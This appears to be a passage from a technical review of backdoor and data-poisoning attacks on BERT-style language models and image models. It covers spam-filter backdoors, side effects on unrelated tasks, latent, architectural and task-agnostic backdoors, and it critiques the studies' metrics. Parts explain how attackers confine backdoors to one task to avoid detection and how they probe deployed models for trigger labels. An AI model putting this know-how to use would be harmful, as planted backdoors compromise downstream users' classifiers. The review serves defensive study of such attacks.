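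With Ling-Spam, RIPPLES flips 2.7 points more spam than it does with full data, but clean F1 is 30 points lower. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* rates a filter by dividing the number of spam messages the user would have to delete by hand without it by the number of mistakes it makes, weighted by how serious they are. If half of the mail is spam and both kinds of mistake count equally, this ratio is about 50 for the clean model and less than 2 for the RIPPLES model. If blocking a legitimate email counts nine times as much as missing a spam email, the RIPPLES model is worse than no filter once it blocks more than about 5% of legitimate mail. A victim would probably reject it, and the attacker would then gain nothing from its LFR.

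### What a filter that blocks nothing would score

Suppose a filter answers "not spam" to every email, and let p be the share of legitimate mail in the test set. All spam gets through, with or without triggers, so the LFR is 100%. The filter finds every legitimate email, and a share p of its "not spam" answers is correct, which gives that class an F1 of 2p/(1+p). The F1 for spam is zero because the filter never finds any. The macro F1 is therefore

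$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p} + 0\right) = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

For this to equal BadNet's 0.41, p would have to be 0.41/0.59, or about 0.70.

Kurita and colleagues do not report the class balance of their Enron test data. The complete corpus has 16,545 legitimate emails and 17,171 spam emails, so p is 0.49 and a constant answer would score only 0.33. However, the balance varies within the corpus. Singh (2019), in *User-centered Spam Detection using Linear and Non-Linear Machine Learning Models*, describes the corpus as the legitimate mail of six Enron employees combined with spam from four sources. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, which introduced the corpus in 2006, varied the proportions to imitate real mailboxes. Legitimate mail makes up about 25% to 29% of three of the six sets and 71% to 75% of the other three. A test set drawn mostly from those last three sets could have a p of 0.70.

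BadNet's result is close to that of a filter that always gives the same answer, even if the test set has the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the whole corpus. If 49% of the test messages are legitimate, a filter that blocks none of them and catches only 8% of the spam has a macro F1 of 0.41. If 61% are legitimate, a filter with the same F1 that blocks none of them catches 3% of the spam, about the share of triggered spam that the BadNet models still catch. The two BadNet models also have the same F1 to three digits despite learning from different corpora, as one would expect if both nearly always give the same answer.

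A filter that blocks almost all ordinary mail but lets triggered spam through could also have a low F1 and a high LFR, so these figures do not prove that the answer was "not spam". Such a filter seems less likely, because half of the attacker's training emails carry triggers and the label "not spam". If the original emails are evenly balanced, three quarters of the training labels are "not spam". The share of untriggered spam that each model misses would settle the question, but the study reports only the LFR and F1.

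### How much of the LFR comes from the trigger

The trigger's effect is the LFR minus the share of spam that the same model misses without triggers. That share is unknown, but clean F1 puts an upper limit on it. The share is largest if all of the model's errors are missed spam. The following limits assume a test set with equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail.

| Model | LFR | Most spam it could miss without triggers | Smallest possible effect of the trigger |
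|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES, Enron | 57.8% | 2% | 55 points |
| RIPPLES, Ling-Spam | 60.5% | 57% | 3 points |
| BadNet, Enron | 97.1% | 93% | 4 points |
| BadNet, Ling-Spam | 97.3% | 93% | 5 points |

The full-data RIPPLES model clearly has a backdoor. The Ling-Spam version may have one almost as strong, or it may be a poor filter that misses most spam even without the trigger. If 70% of the test emails were legitimate, the Ling-Spam version could miss up to 66% of ordinary spam, which is more than its LFR, so the trigger might have no effect. The lower limit for the full-data model would hardly change.

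RIPPLe with Ling-Spam has a different problem. Its LFR is only 24.5%, so missed spam cannot account for its low F1 unless the triggers helped the filter catch spam. If they did not, the filter must have blocked legitimate mail, at least 39% of it on an evenly balanced test set.

With Ling-Spam, the embedding surgery in RIPPLES raised the LFR by 36 points over RIPPLe, while F1 hardly changed. This is some evidence that the trigger works in the RIPPLES model. But two damaged filters with similar F1 scores can make different mistakes, so the RIPPLES model may just miss more ordinary spam.

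### Strong signals and long emails

Kurita and colleagues conjecture that spam is hard to disguise because it contains strong signals, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. Spam is easy to recognise. Androutsopoulos and colleagues, who compiled the Ling-Spam dataset, call the language of spam a distinctive genre. When blocking a legitimate message and letting spam through were counted as equally bad, their best filter checked only whether each of 100 words was present. It still caught 83% of the spam, and 99.5% of the messages it blocked were spam.

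Inserted words can still override those signals. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters without backdoors, built from BERT and the language model GPT-2. After two epochs of training on Enron, the GPT-2 filter missed about 1% of spam. The study then added "magic words" to the spam, having identified 11 such words for Enron. Inserted after the first sentence, they made the filters miss roughly 27% to 53% of spam, and they had more effect near the start of an email than further down. By contrast, Kurita and colleagues' clean model misses only 0.4% of spam containing 30 meaningless strings. The effect evidently depends more on what the filter has learned about the inserted words than on how many there are.

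Embedding surgery gives meaningless strings a similar advantage. For Enron, the replacement vector is an average over words such as "vince", "thanks", "louise" and "attached", plus the two pieces of "Enron". RIPPLe without surgery left no backdoor with full data, so the 57.8% for RIPPLES seems to depend on this vector. A clean filter might show much of the same effect if someone pasted 30 typical office words into a spam email. Kurita and colleagues did not test this on spam, since they tried surgery without poisoned training only on sentiment.

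The comparison between tasks also only partly supports the conjecture. If clear signals were the main obstacle, toxicity should have been the easiest task to attack, because the clean model performs worst on it. But BadNet with a proxy reached at most 79.5% on toxicity, compared with 100% on sentiment using Yelp or Amazon reviews.

Emails are also long, at about 328 words on average, but the surrounding text dilutes their triggers no more, on average, than in the other tasks. All three tasks have roughly one trigger for every eleven words.

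Dilution could still matter in individual emails. Thirty triggers make up 23% of an email that originally had 100 words, but only 2% of one that had 1,500. Kurita and colleagues note that an Enron entry is a chain of several emails, each of which contains far fewer than 30 triggers. The attack uses only five different trigger strings, so each appears about six times in an email, and the sixth copy may add less than the first. BERT processes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so triggers beyond that point have no effect.

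The layerwise study provides evidence against dilution as the main cause. Ordinary poisoned training with full data flipped the classification of 33.6% of Enron spam with only one trigger per email, compared with 30 in the 2020 experiments. The victim model's learning rate was also higher than in 2020.

### The proxy and the training settings

Ling-Spam consists of 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of its compilers received, which makes it an unusual stand-in for office mail. "Positive" means much the same in every sentiment dataset, and words like "great" indicate it in most of them. But "not spam" covers whatever a particular group of people writes about, so this class probably varies more between email collections than spam does. The attacker targets this class and therefore depends on the part of the proxy that is least like the victim's data.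 The replacement words for Ling-Spam include "language" and "linguistics", which are unlikely to make an email look like Enron business.

However, a difference in content should matter less after the victim fine-tunes. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) applied a phishing classifier trained on Enron to a different collection of workplace emails. The classifier transferred poorly, but after fine-tuning on examples from the new collection, it reached an F1 of 1.000 on a random split. This was a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and a random split can put near-copies of the same email in both training and test data. Still, the 2020 victim also fine-tunes on the target data, with three passes through Enron, so an F1 that remains at 68 suggests damaged weights or failed training more than a difference in subject.

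Ling-Spam's small size is a plausible cause of such damage. RIPPLe and RIPPLES are set to train for 5,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 160,000 examples in total. That is about 5 passes through the whole Enron corpus but 55 through Ling-Spam. If half of the Ling-Spam messages receive triggers at random, only about 240 of them are spam with a false label, and the model trains on these repeatedly. The layerwise study made only five passes through its poisoning data, and its victim models kept an F1 of at least 98.6 when the attacker used Ling-Spam.

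The attacker does not use Ling-Spam in the full-data setting, so the proxy's content and size cannot explain those results, but the training settings might. Kurita and colleagues reused the number of steps they had chosen on film reviews, and they did not tune the learning rate or batch size for any task. The only training setting they changed for spam was the weight of the RIPPLe penalty, from 0.1 to 0.00001.

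With a penalty 10,000 times weaker, RIPPLe should behave much more like BadNet, which has no penalty. Yet with full data, one method produced a normal filter with no backdoor and the other produced a filter that hardly works. The two may have trained for different numbers of steps, but such a large contrast also suggests that training was unstable and that small differences decided the outcome. The victim's training was fragile too, since the clean loss diverged at learning rates above 2e-5. In the layerwise study, however, victims fine-tuned at 5e-5 and every Enron model kept an F1 above 98, so training on emails is not always this fragile.

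Poor training settings are therefore the best explanation for the collapse in clean performance, which the small proxy probably made worse. They may not explain why RIPPLES with full data, whose clean performance was normal, flipped only 57.8% of the spam. Possible causes of that low rate include strong signals, uneven trigger density, and a backdoor that was already weak at release.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

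A researcher could resolve some of the uncertainty without any new training. They could run each poisoned model on the same spam emails with and without triggers, then group the results by email length and by a clean model's confidence that the email is spam. The difference between the miss rates with and without triggers would directly measure the trigger's effect.

To separate the proxy from the training settings, the researcher would need to poison new models with at least three datasets: the full Enron training set, Ling-Spam, and a sample of Enron with the same size and share of spam as Ling-Spam. Each attack would need several runs with the 2020 settings and several with settings chosen for that dataset. The explanations predict different results:

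| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Strong signals in spam | Among emails of similar length, the trigger fails most often on those a clean model finds most obvious |
| Diluted triggers | Failures are concentrated in long emails and become rarer when the number of triggers rises with length |
| Small proxy | The small Enron sample lowers clean F1 about as much as Ling-Spam does |
| Linguistics content | Ling-Spam does clearly worse than the Enron sample of the same size |
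| Settings from film reviews | New settings restore clean F1 and raise the trigger's effect, even with full data |

More than one of these results could occur, since the causes may act together. The six Enron mailboxes would allow a further test of the conjecture about strong signals. According to Singh, the fourth is the easiest to filter and the first is the hardest. If spam resists the backdoor because it is so easy to recognise, the same attack should work better on the first mailbox than on the fourth, provided that the emails are matched for length and the victim models train for the same number of steps.

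## When the victim's task has different labels

In the sentiment, toxicity and spam experiments, the attacker and the victim used the same two labels, so the attacker's target class still existed after fine-tuning. When the victim's labels are different, the trigger may still change the model's predictions, but the attacker no longer controls which label triggered texts receive, because the victim's new classification head determines it.

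### What the new head does with the trigger

The simplest kind of head has a weight vector w_j and a bias b_j for each label j. Given the encoder's vector h for a text, it computes the score s_j = w_j·h + b_j for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. If the trigger moves every text to nearly the same point c in the vector space, all triggered texts receive the label

$$\arg\max_j \,(w_j \cdot c + b_j)$$

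The attacker determines c, but the victim's training determines the head's weights and biases. Suppose c is (4, 1) and the biases are zero. One victim's head has weights (0.2, 0.9) for sport and (0.6, −0.3) for technology. The scores at c are 1.7 for sport and 2.1 for technology, so the head labels triggered articles as technology. Another victim's head differs only in its weights for sport, which are (0.3, 1.0). Its score for sport is 2.2, so it labels triggered articles as sport. Both heads may do equally well on ordinary articles. If few ordinary articles have vectors near c, the victim's clean data have little effect on which label the head assigns there.

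The trigger may also have no effect on the new task. Let δ be the shift that the trigger causes in a text's vector. If a is the text's original label, the trigger can change it to b only if

$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot\delta > s_a - s_b$$

In words, the shift must raise b's score relative to a's by more than a's lead. To plant a sentiment backdoor, the attacker only has to shift texts across the boundary between two labels. If the new head gives the direction of that shift the same weight for every topic, the left-hand side of the inequality is zero. The trigger then leaves the predictions unchanged, even though the encoder still responds to it as the attacker intended.

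### Sentiment backdoors on unrelated tasks

Zhang and colleagues call a backdoor's side effects on other tasks "backdoor complications". In *The Ripple Effect*, they measured these in BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5, language models with 110 to 220 million parameters. They planted the backdoors using either IMDb or AG News, whose articles are labeled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Each trigger was an ordinary word, such as "Trump" or "Bolshevik", that replaced the first word in 1% of the attacker's training texts.

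They then froze each encoder and trained new heads on four other tasks. One was IMDb or AG News, whichever the attacker had not used. The others were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), classifying text as female, male or gender-neutral (MGB), and sorting descriptions of things into 14 kinds such as Company, Athlete and Animal (DBPedia). To test a model, they replaced the first word of every test text with the trigger and compared the distribution of predicted labels with that for the unaltered texts.

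In BERT, a backdoor that linked "Trump" to negative reviews made the model label most triggered CoLA sentences unacceptable, while one that linked it to positive reviews made the model label most of them acceptable. The attacker's choice of target therefore still mattered on a task whose labels also express approval and disapproval. On MGB, both backdoors made the model predict mostly "female" for triggered inputs, so the trigger had a strong effect but the choice of target made little difference.

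DBPedia gives the most striking result. The BERT model with the "negative" backdoor labelled 6.09% of the clean texts as Animal and 3.98% as Company. When the texts began with "Trump", it labelled 99.88% as Animal and 0.11% as Company, and the other twelve labels received almost nothing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is therefore

$$D_{KL} \approx 0.9988\,\log\frac{0.9988}{0.0609} + 0.0011\,\log\frac{0.0011}{0.0398} \approx 2.794 - 0.004 = 2.79$$

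The size of the backdoor's effect on DBPedia varied greatly between models. For each "Trump" backdoor planted on IMDb, the table gives the most common label among triggered DBPedia texts, its share, and the divergence.

| Model | Target "positive" | Divergence | Target "negative" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Album, 80.8% | 0.96 | Animal, 99.9% | 2.79 |
| BART | Office Holder, 12.2% | 0.03 | Written Work, 70.9% | 1.68 |
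| GPT-2 | Office Holder, 56.5% | 1.59 | Animal, 99.4% | 2.63 |
| T5 | Film, 34.9% | 0.35 | Company, 100% | 3.80 |

All eight backdoors had an ASR of at least 99.96% on IMDb film reviews, so success on the attacker's own task did not predict the strength of the side effect. BART's "positive" backdoor, for example, barely changed the distribution of labels on DBPedia. Fine-tuning cannot have erased the backdoor, because the encoder was frozen.

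The inequality above suggests that BART's shift toward "positive" may lie mostly in a direction that barely affects the DBPedia head's output. The same backdoor also had little effect on classifying the topics of cancer papers (a divergence of 0.003) and online products (0.013), but a strong effect on hate-speech detection (0.66), which relies on features similar to those used for sentiment. Another possibility is that the discarded head contained part of the backdoor, since BART's head has two layers and the other models' heads have one. But BART's "negative" backdoor had a strong effect on DBPedia with the same kind of head, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

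Backdoors planted on AG News had more consistent effects on DBPedia, with a divergence above 1.5 in all 32 combinations of model, trigger and target. Both datasets label texts by topic, so this also fits the idea that a trigger's effect carries over best when the new head relies on the same features as the old one.

The divergence is a poor measure for comparing results across tasks. If every triggered text receives the same label, the divergence equals −log Q, where Q is the share of clean texts that the model gives that label. T5's divergence of 3.80 is higher than BERT's 2.79 mainly because the T5 model labelled only about 2% of clean texts as Company, not because its trigger was much more reliable. With two equally common labels, the divergence is at most log 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches when every triggered text receives the same label.

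The clean shares also show that BERT's DBPedia classifier was poor. The test set has 1,000 texts per class, so a perfect model would assign each label to 7.1% of them. The model with the "negative" backdoor chose Album for 17.4% of clean texts and Written Work for 1.4%. Together with the other deviations, these imply that it misclassified at least 20% of the clean texts. A victim who saw such errors might fine-tune the encoder as well. But the side effect doesn't require a poor classifier, since GPT-2's clean labels were spread almost evenly and the trigger still made it label 99.4% of texts Animal.

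Zhang and colleagues also found side effects in OPT-1.3B, which is larger than these four models. They planted a backdoor in it and trained a head to decide whether tweets described real disasters. The model divided clean tweets equally between the two labels but gave 98.8% of triggered tweets the same label. Its divergence on cancer papers was only 0.003, so a larger model can also show a strong effect on one task and almost none on another.

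A backdoor without a target class can have the same kind of effect. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave triggered AG News articles random wrong labels, which reduced accuracy on such articles to 2.1%. They then trained a sentiment head on the BERT encoder. It divided clean film reviews almost evenly between labels but assigned the same label to 99.3% of triggered reviews, even though the attacker hadn't chosen that label.

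### Whether related meanings explain the new labels

If the attacker's target has a close counterpart in the victim's label set, the new head might assign that counterpart to triggered texts. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the AG News target with the label that BERT most often gave to triggered DBPedia texts. The trigger was always "Trump".

| AG News target | DBPedia label | Share of triggered texts |
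|---|---|---|
| Business | Company | 100% |
| Sports | Athlete | 99.99% |
| World | Office Holder | 99.94% |
| Sci/Tech | Animal | 98.87% |

The meaning of the trigger word cannot explain this pattern, because the same word led to four different labels. Business and Sports were matched with labels of similar meaning, but Zhang and colleagues saw no such relation for World or Sci/Tech, and they ruled out similar meanings as the root cause of the side effects.

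Their evidence on those two targets is inconclusive. World news often concerns politicians, and the "Trump" backdoor targeting World made all four models classify at least 99.9% of triggered texts as Office Holder. DBPedia's descriptions of animals often use scientific language, so they might be closer to Sci/Tech articles than to articles on the other three topics. With "Bolshevik" as the trigger, the backdoor targeting Sci/Tech made BERT, BART and T5 classify triggered texts mainly as Animal, but GPT-2 classified 99.7% of them as Written Work.

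In BART, the "Bolshevik" backdoor targeting Business is a better counterexample, because it sent 99.99% of texts to Plant, meaning vegetation, even though Company was available. A negative film review also has no obvious connection with animals. So related meanings seem to make some outcomes more likely without guaranteeing them.

The repeated matches suggest that the outcomes are not random. When the encoder is frozen and the head has one layer, training the head is a convex problem, so different runs cannot get stuck in separate local minima. Two victims with the same encoder and data should therefore end up with nearly the same head, and triggered texts should receive the same label. The attacker is uncertain about the label mostly because they do not know the victim's data. Zhang and colleagues did not test how much the label changes between victims who do similar tasks with different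 datasets.

Because the encoder was frozen, these results show only how a new head labels triggered inputs when the backdoor is intact. Full fine-tuning could move the triggered vectors, spread them out, or remove the trigger's effect on the encoder.

### Confining the backdoor to one task

Side effects are a problem for an attacker who wants to remain undetected. For example, a victim who isn't searching for a backdoor may still notice that a topic classifier puts every article mentioning Trump under Sports, since the word occurs in ordinary news.

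Side effects also help a defender find a backdoor. If the backdoor affects many tasks, the defender could run Kurita and colleagues' vocabulary scan with any convenient classifier built on the encoder, without knowing which task the attacker targeted. The defender should compare each text's label with and without the inserted word, because a trigger that swapped the labels of equal numbers of sport and business articles would leave the overall shares unchanged and the divergence at zero.

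Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker can largely remove these side effects by training on a few other tasks while planting the backdoor. The texts for the other tasks contain the trigger word but keep their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore the trigger outside the target task. They used four such tasks and tested the models on ten tasks from datasets the attacker had not used.

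For sentiment backdoors triggered by "Trump", the extra training increased the number of combinations of model, target and task with a divergence below 0.1 from 16 to 72, out of 80. The original 16 were all in BART or T5. The ASR on the original sentiment task stayed above 99.5%, although clean accuracy fell by up to 4.4 points in GPT-2.

The threshold of 0.1 is generous. With two equally common labels, a divergence of 0.1 is a shift from a 50–50 split to about 72–28, which a defender could detect with a modest sample of texts. Many values were far lower, but some effects remained strong. In GPT-2, the "positive" backdoor had a divergence of 0.44 on the task of identifying tweets related to suicide.

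The method also worked less well for backdoors planted on AG News. With "Trump" as the trigger, 44 of 160 combinations still had a divergence above 0.1. For one T5 backdoor, the divergence fell only from 1.72 to 1.16 on the disaster tweets. The number of topics may matter, or the four extra tasks may have been a worse match for a news backdoor. A scan on an unrelated task could still expose some of these models, but a negative result would not show that a model is safe.

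A defence can remove the side effects too, but in the one test that Zhang and colleagues ran, it also made the model much less accurate on its original task. They applied a backdoor-removal method called RECIPE to a BERT encoder with an AG News backdoor before training new heads. The divergence fell from 0.60 to 0.003 on IMDb and from 1.06 to 0.06 on CoLA, but accuracy on AG News fell from 92.1% to 26.5%, barely better than guessing among four topics. A badly damaged encoder would also give similar outputs for clean and triggered texts, so the low divergence is weak evidence that the defence removed only the backdoor. The encoder may instead have remained useful but no longer matched the old AG News head, in which case retraining that head would restore some of the accuracy.

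### When the new labels have close counterparts

An attacker who confines a backdoor still wants it to work for victims who do nearly the same task. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does with two pairs of datasets, IMDb and SST-2 for sentiment, and AG News and BBC News for topics. In the topic pair, the victim's labels included Business, Sport and Tech, which are close to three of the attacker's four labels.

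For sentiment, the ASR with the trigger "Trump" ranged from 61.5% to 96.1%. Half of the test texts already belong to the target class, and the ASR counts them too. The lowest ASR, for BART with the target "positive", therefore implies that the model labeled only about 23% to 32% of negative passages as positive when they contained the trigger, compared with an error rate of about 9% on clean passages. The highest ASR, for GPT-2 with the target "negative", implies that the model labeled at least 92% of positive passages as negative.

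On BBC News, a BART backdoor targeting Sci/Tech had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.7%, but one targeting Sports reached only 30.9%. The test set has 320 articles, a quarter of them about sport. If those 80 articles kept their correct label, the trigger changed only 19 of the other 240 to Sport, or 8%. The attacker had little control even though the target class almost exactly matched BBC's Sport label and BART classified 97.5% of clean articles correctly.

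If the victim froze the encoder here, as in the main experiments, the weak results must come from the new head or from differences between the two sets of texts. The confinement method might also have contributed by teaching the model to ignore the trigger in texts unlike the attacker's. Zhang and colleagues do not report results on these two pairs for backdoors without confinement, so their experiment does not show how much each cause contributed.

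### From US to Swedish traffic signs

The same problem appeared earlier in image models. Gu and colleagues trained their US traffic-sign model to assign random wrong labels to signs with a small yellow square, so the backdoor had no single target class. The simulated victim kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on Swedish signs.

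| Swedish classifier | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Built on an honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on the backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger reduced accuracy by 13.3 points in the backdoored model and 2.5 points in the clean one, so about 11 points of the drop are due to the backdoor. The clean model serves as a control because the trigger, a square stuck on a sign, can hide useful detail. On warning signs, the trigger lowered the clean model's accuracy by 17 points and the backdoored model's by 23, so only about 6 points are due to the backdoor.

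Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only to the trigger. The same neurons responded to triggered Swedish signs, as expected, because the victim left the convolutional layers unchanged. The trigger therefore still affected the features, which disrupted the new classifier. However, an overall loss of accuracy doesn't show whether most of the errors went to one class, so the experiment doesn't show that the attacker could have made the classifier mistake a Swedish sign for a particular other sign.

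The larger drop of 25% in the paper's abstract comes from a version of the attack in which Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons that detect the trigger. Amplifying them by a factor of 20 reduced accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs. Beyond a factor of 50, clean accuracy kept falling but the gap between clean and triggered signs stayed at about 28 points, so further amplification damaged the whole classifier without making the trigger more selective.

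Zhang and colleagues also tested an image model, with less similar tasks. They planted a backdoor in a network that recognises everyday objects and animals (the CIFAR-10 dataset), then trained it to read house numbers (SVHN). Adding the trigger raised the share of images assigned to one digit from 4.2% to 42.9%, and the divergence was 1.05. Most of the remaining images were spread over four other digits. The trigger clearly changed the predictions, but it did not push nearly all inputs to one label, as it did in many of the text experiments.

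### Targeting a class that the victim will add

An attacker can regain control by tying the trigger to a class that the victim's own data will include. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li et al., 2019) calls this a latent backdoor. Suppose the attacker wants a future face-recognition system to mistake anyone with a certain tattoo for Elon Musk. They train a general face model to produce nearly the same internal features for a face with the tattoo as for photographs of Musk, then publish the model without a "Musk" label. If a company later fine-tunes the model to recognise a group that includes Musk, training on its own photographs of him links those features to his label in the new head. The model then mistakes people with the tattoo for Musk, even though the attacker never changed the company's data.

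A latent backdoor gives the attacker more control than in the DBPedia experiments because it moves triggered images to a region that the target class occupies. Any accurate head must give that region the target label, whatever name or number the victim uses for it. When a sentiment backdoor moves DBPedia descriptions to an unusual part of the vector space, there are few clean examples there to determine the label.

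The attack works only if the victim's task includes the target class. The attacker also needs examples of that class and has to anticipate the kind of task, but does not need to see the victim's dataset or know the full list of labels.

Yao and colleagues also assume that the victim leaves the layers containing the backdoor frozen. They argue that this is realistic because publishers usually recommend which layers to freeze, and official tutorials at the time suggested retraining only the last layer. Of the four defences they tested, only fine-tuning several layers disrupted the backdoor, though this may lower accuracy on clean inputs.

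Later work confirms that this assumption matters. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) cites a fall in the latent backdoor's ASR from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tunes every layer. The paper also reports its own test of the attack, as one of several comparisons. In that test, the victim fine-tunes the whole model, and the attacker and victim use different collections of aerial images that both include the class "parking lot". The flip rate in the table counts only images from other classes that the model did not label as parking lots without the trigger.

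| Attack on ResNet-50 | ASR | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Hibernated | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| FAB | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Poison-then-Hide | 94.1% | 87.5% |

The Hibernated and FAB attacks assume that the victim's task closely resembles the one the attacker prepared for. Poison-then-Hide did much better, averaged over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of less than 2 points either way. This is good evidence that a targeted backdoor can survive full fine-tuning when the two datasets share the target class. Latent backdoors failed under full fine-tuning, but this result means that not every attack of this kind does.

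However, Jin and colleagues require the target class to keep its meaning, and they write that their attack is "not claimed to transfer to arbitrary unrelated tasks". Their attacker has a small dataset for the expected task, so the attack doesn't handle a wholly unknown label set, the case task-agnostic backdoors are meant to address.

Jin and colleagues also tested tissue images from different hospitals, with "no tumor" as the target. On ResNet-50, the latent backdoor had an ASR of 57.0% but a flip rate of only 1.9%. Nearly all of its apparent success came from images that the model would have labelled "no tumor" anyway.

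### A backdoor in the network's architecture

Most backdoors are in the weights, which the victim can change. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) instead built one into the network's structure. They connected the input image directly to a later layer through a fixed component that adds a large signal when it detects a small checkerboard pattern. The component has no trainable weights, so fine-tuning cannot overwrite it.

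One experiment compared an architectural backdoor with a BadNet backdoor and a "handcrafted" one, which an attacker makes by directly editing the weights of a finished network. The models were trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned on Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data, and the BadNet backdoor faded gradually. The architectural backdoor remained, but the class it produced sometimes changed during fine-tuning.

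The changing class shows that a trigger can keep its full effect while the attacker has no control over which label it produces. The large signal reaches the later layers on every triggered image, but the victim's training keeps changing how those layers convert it into a label. Accuracy on triggered images can also be a misleading measure of the backdoor's strength. If the model gives every triggered image the same label, its accuracy equals that label's share of the test set, so a change of label can change the accuracy even if the backdoor is equally strong.

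This experiment changed the domain more than the labels. Bober-Irizar and colleagues selected ten classes that matched across the German and Belgian datasets, partly to make the transfer easier. Even with matching classes, the attacker could not choose which class the model predicted, because the added component feeds into all output classes in the same way. The gradual loss of the BadNet backdoor is also only weak evidence about unrelated tasks, where fine-tuning might change the weights more.

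They tested a larger change by discarding all of an object classifier's weights and training the same architecture from scratch to recognise celebrities. The BadNet and handcrafted backdoors disappeared with the old weights. The architectural one survived, and in the paper's example, the model identified every triggered face as Will Smith. A victim can look for an architectural backdoor without knowing its trigger or target, because it requires an unusual connection between the input and the later layers. Inspecting the architecture would not reveal a backdoor stored in the weights.

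## Backdoors planted without knowing the task

An attacker who cannot guess the victim's task has no credible proxy dataset and no target class. But any classifier built on the model will take the encoder's output vector as input, so the attacker can target that vector instead. In a task-agnostic backdoor, the attacker trains the encoder to produce one fixed vector for every text that contains the trigger. Whatever classification head the victim adds should then give all triggered texts the same label. Sentiment backdoors sometimes have this effect on unrelated tasks by accident.

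The attacker does not need data from the task. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* plants its backdoor with unlabelled text from Wikipedia. NeuBA, which Zhang and colleagues describe in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, uses books for language models and ImageNet photographs for image models. Both methods also train the model to treat clean inputs normally. After fine-tuning, a BERT model with the NeuBA backdoor was 0.4 points less accurate than a clean one on SST-2 and equally good at detecting toxicity and spam.

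An attacker who doesn't know the task can't choose in advance which label a trigger will produce. They have to query the victim's fine-tuned model to find out, and they may find that no trigger produces the label they want.

### Two triggers in one class

Suppose a victim sorts news articles into sport, business and technology, and the encoder outputs a vector with two entries. The attacker has planted trigger A, which produces the vector (1, 1), and trigger B, which produces (1, −1). The victim's classification head has no biases, so each label's score is the inner product of its weights and the vector.

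| Label | Weights | Score with trigger A | Score with trigger B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Business | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |
| Technology | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 |

Both triggers make the model label every text as sport, so neither helps an attacker who wants articles labelled as business.

Two more triggers would solve the problem here. One with the vector (−1, 1) would produce business, and one with (−1, −1) would produce technology. But if the head had a bias of 5 toward sport, all four triggers would produce sport.

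The attack's apparent success depends on the averaging method. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports two averages. The first is the mean ASR over triggers, with each trigger scored against the label it usually produces. The second is the mean over labels, using the best trigger's ASR for each label and zero for any label that no trigger reaches. With triggers A and B, the first average is 100% and the second is 33%.

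A simple benchmark helps in judging label coverage, the share of the victim's labels that at least one trigger reaches. If each of k triggers lands on one of C labels at random, the expected coverage is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^k$$

This is also the probability that at least one trigger reaches a particular label. With six triggers, it is 98% when there are two labels and 47% when there are ten.

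### Scoring against a label found afterwards

Zhang and colleagues tested NeuBA on six tasks with two labels each. BERT and RoBERTa classified sentiment, toxicity and spam. Two image models, VGGNet and ViT, separated organic from recyclable waste, cats from dogs, and one traffic sign from another. The ASR was 100% for both labels on every image task and at least 96.7% for RoBERTa. For BERT, it was close to 100% for one label of each task and 92% to 93% for the other.

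These rates are not directly comparable with the LFRs of task-specific attacks. Kurita and colleagues fixed the target class before poisoning, so a trigger that produced the other label would have scored near zero. Zhang and colleagues planted six triggers, fine-tuned the model, and only then checked which label each trigger produced. For each label, they report the ASR of the best trigger, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. If an attacker had to choose one trigger and one label in advance, even a perfectly reliable trigger would produce the wanted label in only about half of attacks.

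Some of the averages also come from uneven runs. For the negative label on SST-2, the mean is 93.05% and the standard deviation is 13.69 points, as would happen if four runs were near 100% and the fifth near 66%.

Reporting only the best trigger can make an attack look much more effective than it is on average. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* tested the six triggers in a NeuBA model that Zhang and colleagues had released. One had an ASR of 98.7%, but the other five ranged from 6.5% to 29.8%, and the average across all six was 31.0%. Triggers planted with the paper's own method averaged 78.3%.

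Du and colleagues got even weaker results for NeuBA. On SST-2, its triggers had a mean ASR of 11.9%, compared with 9.6% for the same words in a clean model. This may understate what NeuBA can do, because they planted the backdoor themselves, apparently with far less training than the 6.4 million examples in the original study. But the triggers in the released model were also weak, and too little training cannot explain that.

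The label that a trigger produces also changed when Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a different random seed. So even an attacker who had the victim's exact dataset would not know the label in advance. By contrast, repeatedly training a one-layer head on a frozen encoder should produce nearly the same head each time.

### Querying the finished model

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes the last step of such an attack as a search through the planted triggers for one that always produces the label the attacker wants. The search is short because the studies plant 3 to 17 triggers, but the attacker has to see the model's decisions. A spammer can do this by sending test messages to their own account, but someone trying to get past a company's internal fraud filter may never learn how it classified a message.

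An attacker may need more than one query to learn which label a trigger produces. Earlier studies entered the trigger word alone and took the model's answer as the trigger's label. Du and colleagues found that a trigger sometimes produces a different label inside a text, so they inserted each trigger into many validation texts and took the most common answer. These labels may also become out of date, because retraining the model with a new random seed can change them.

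### How many labels the triggers reach

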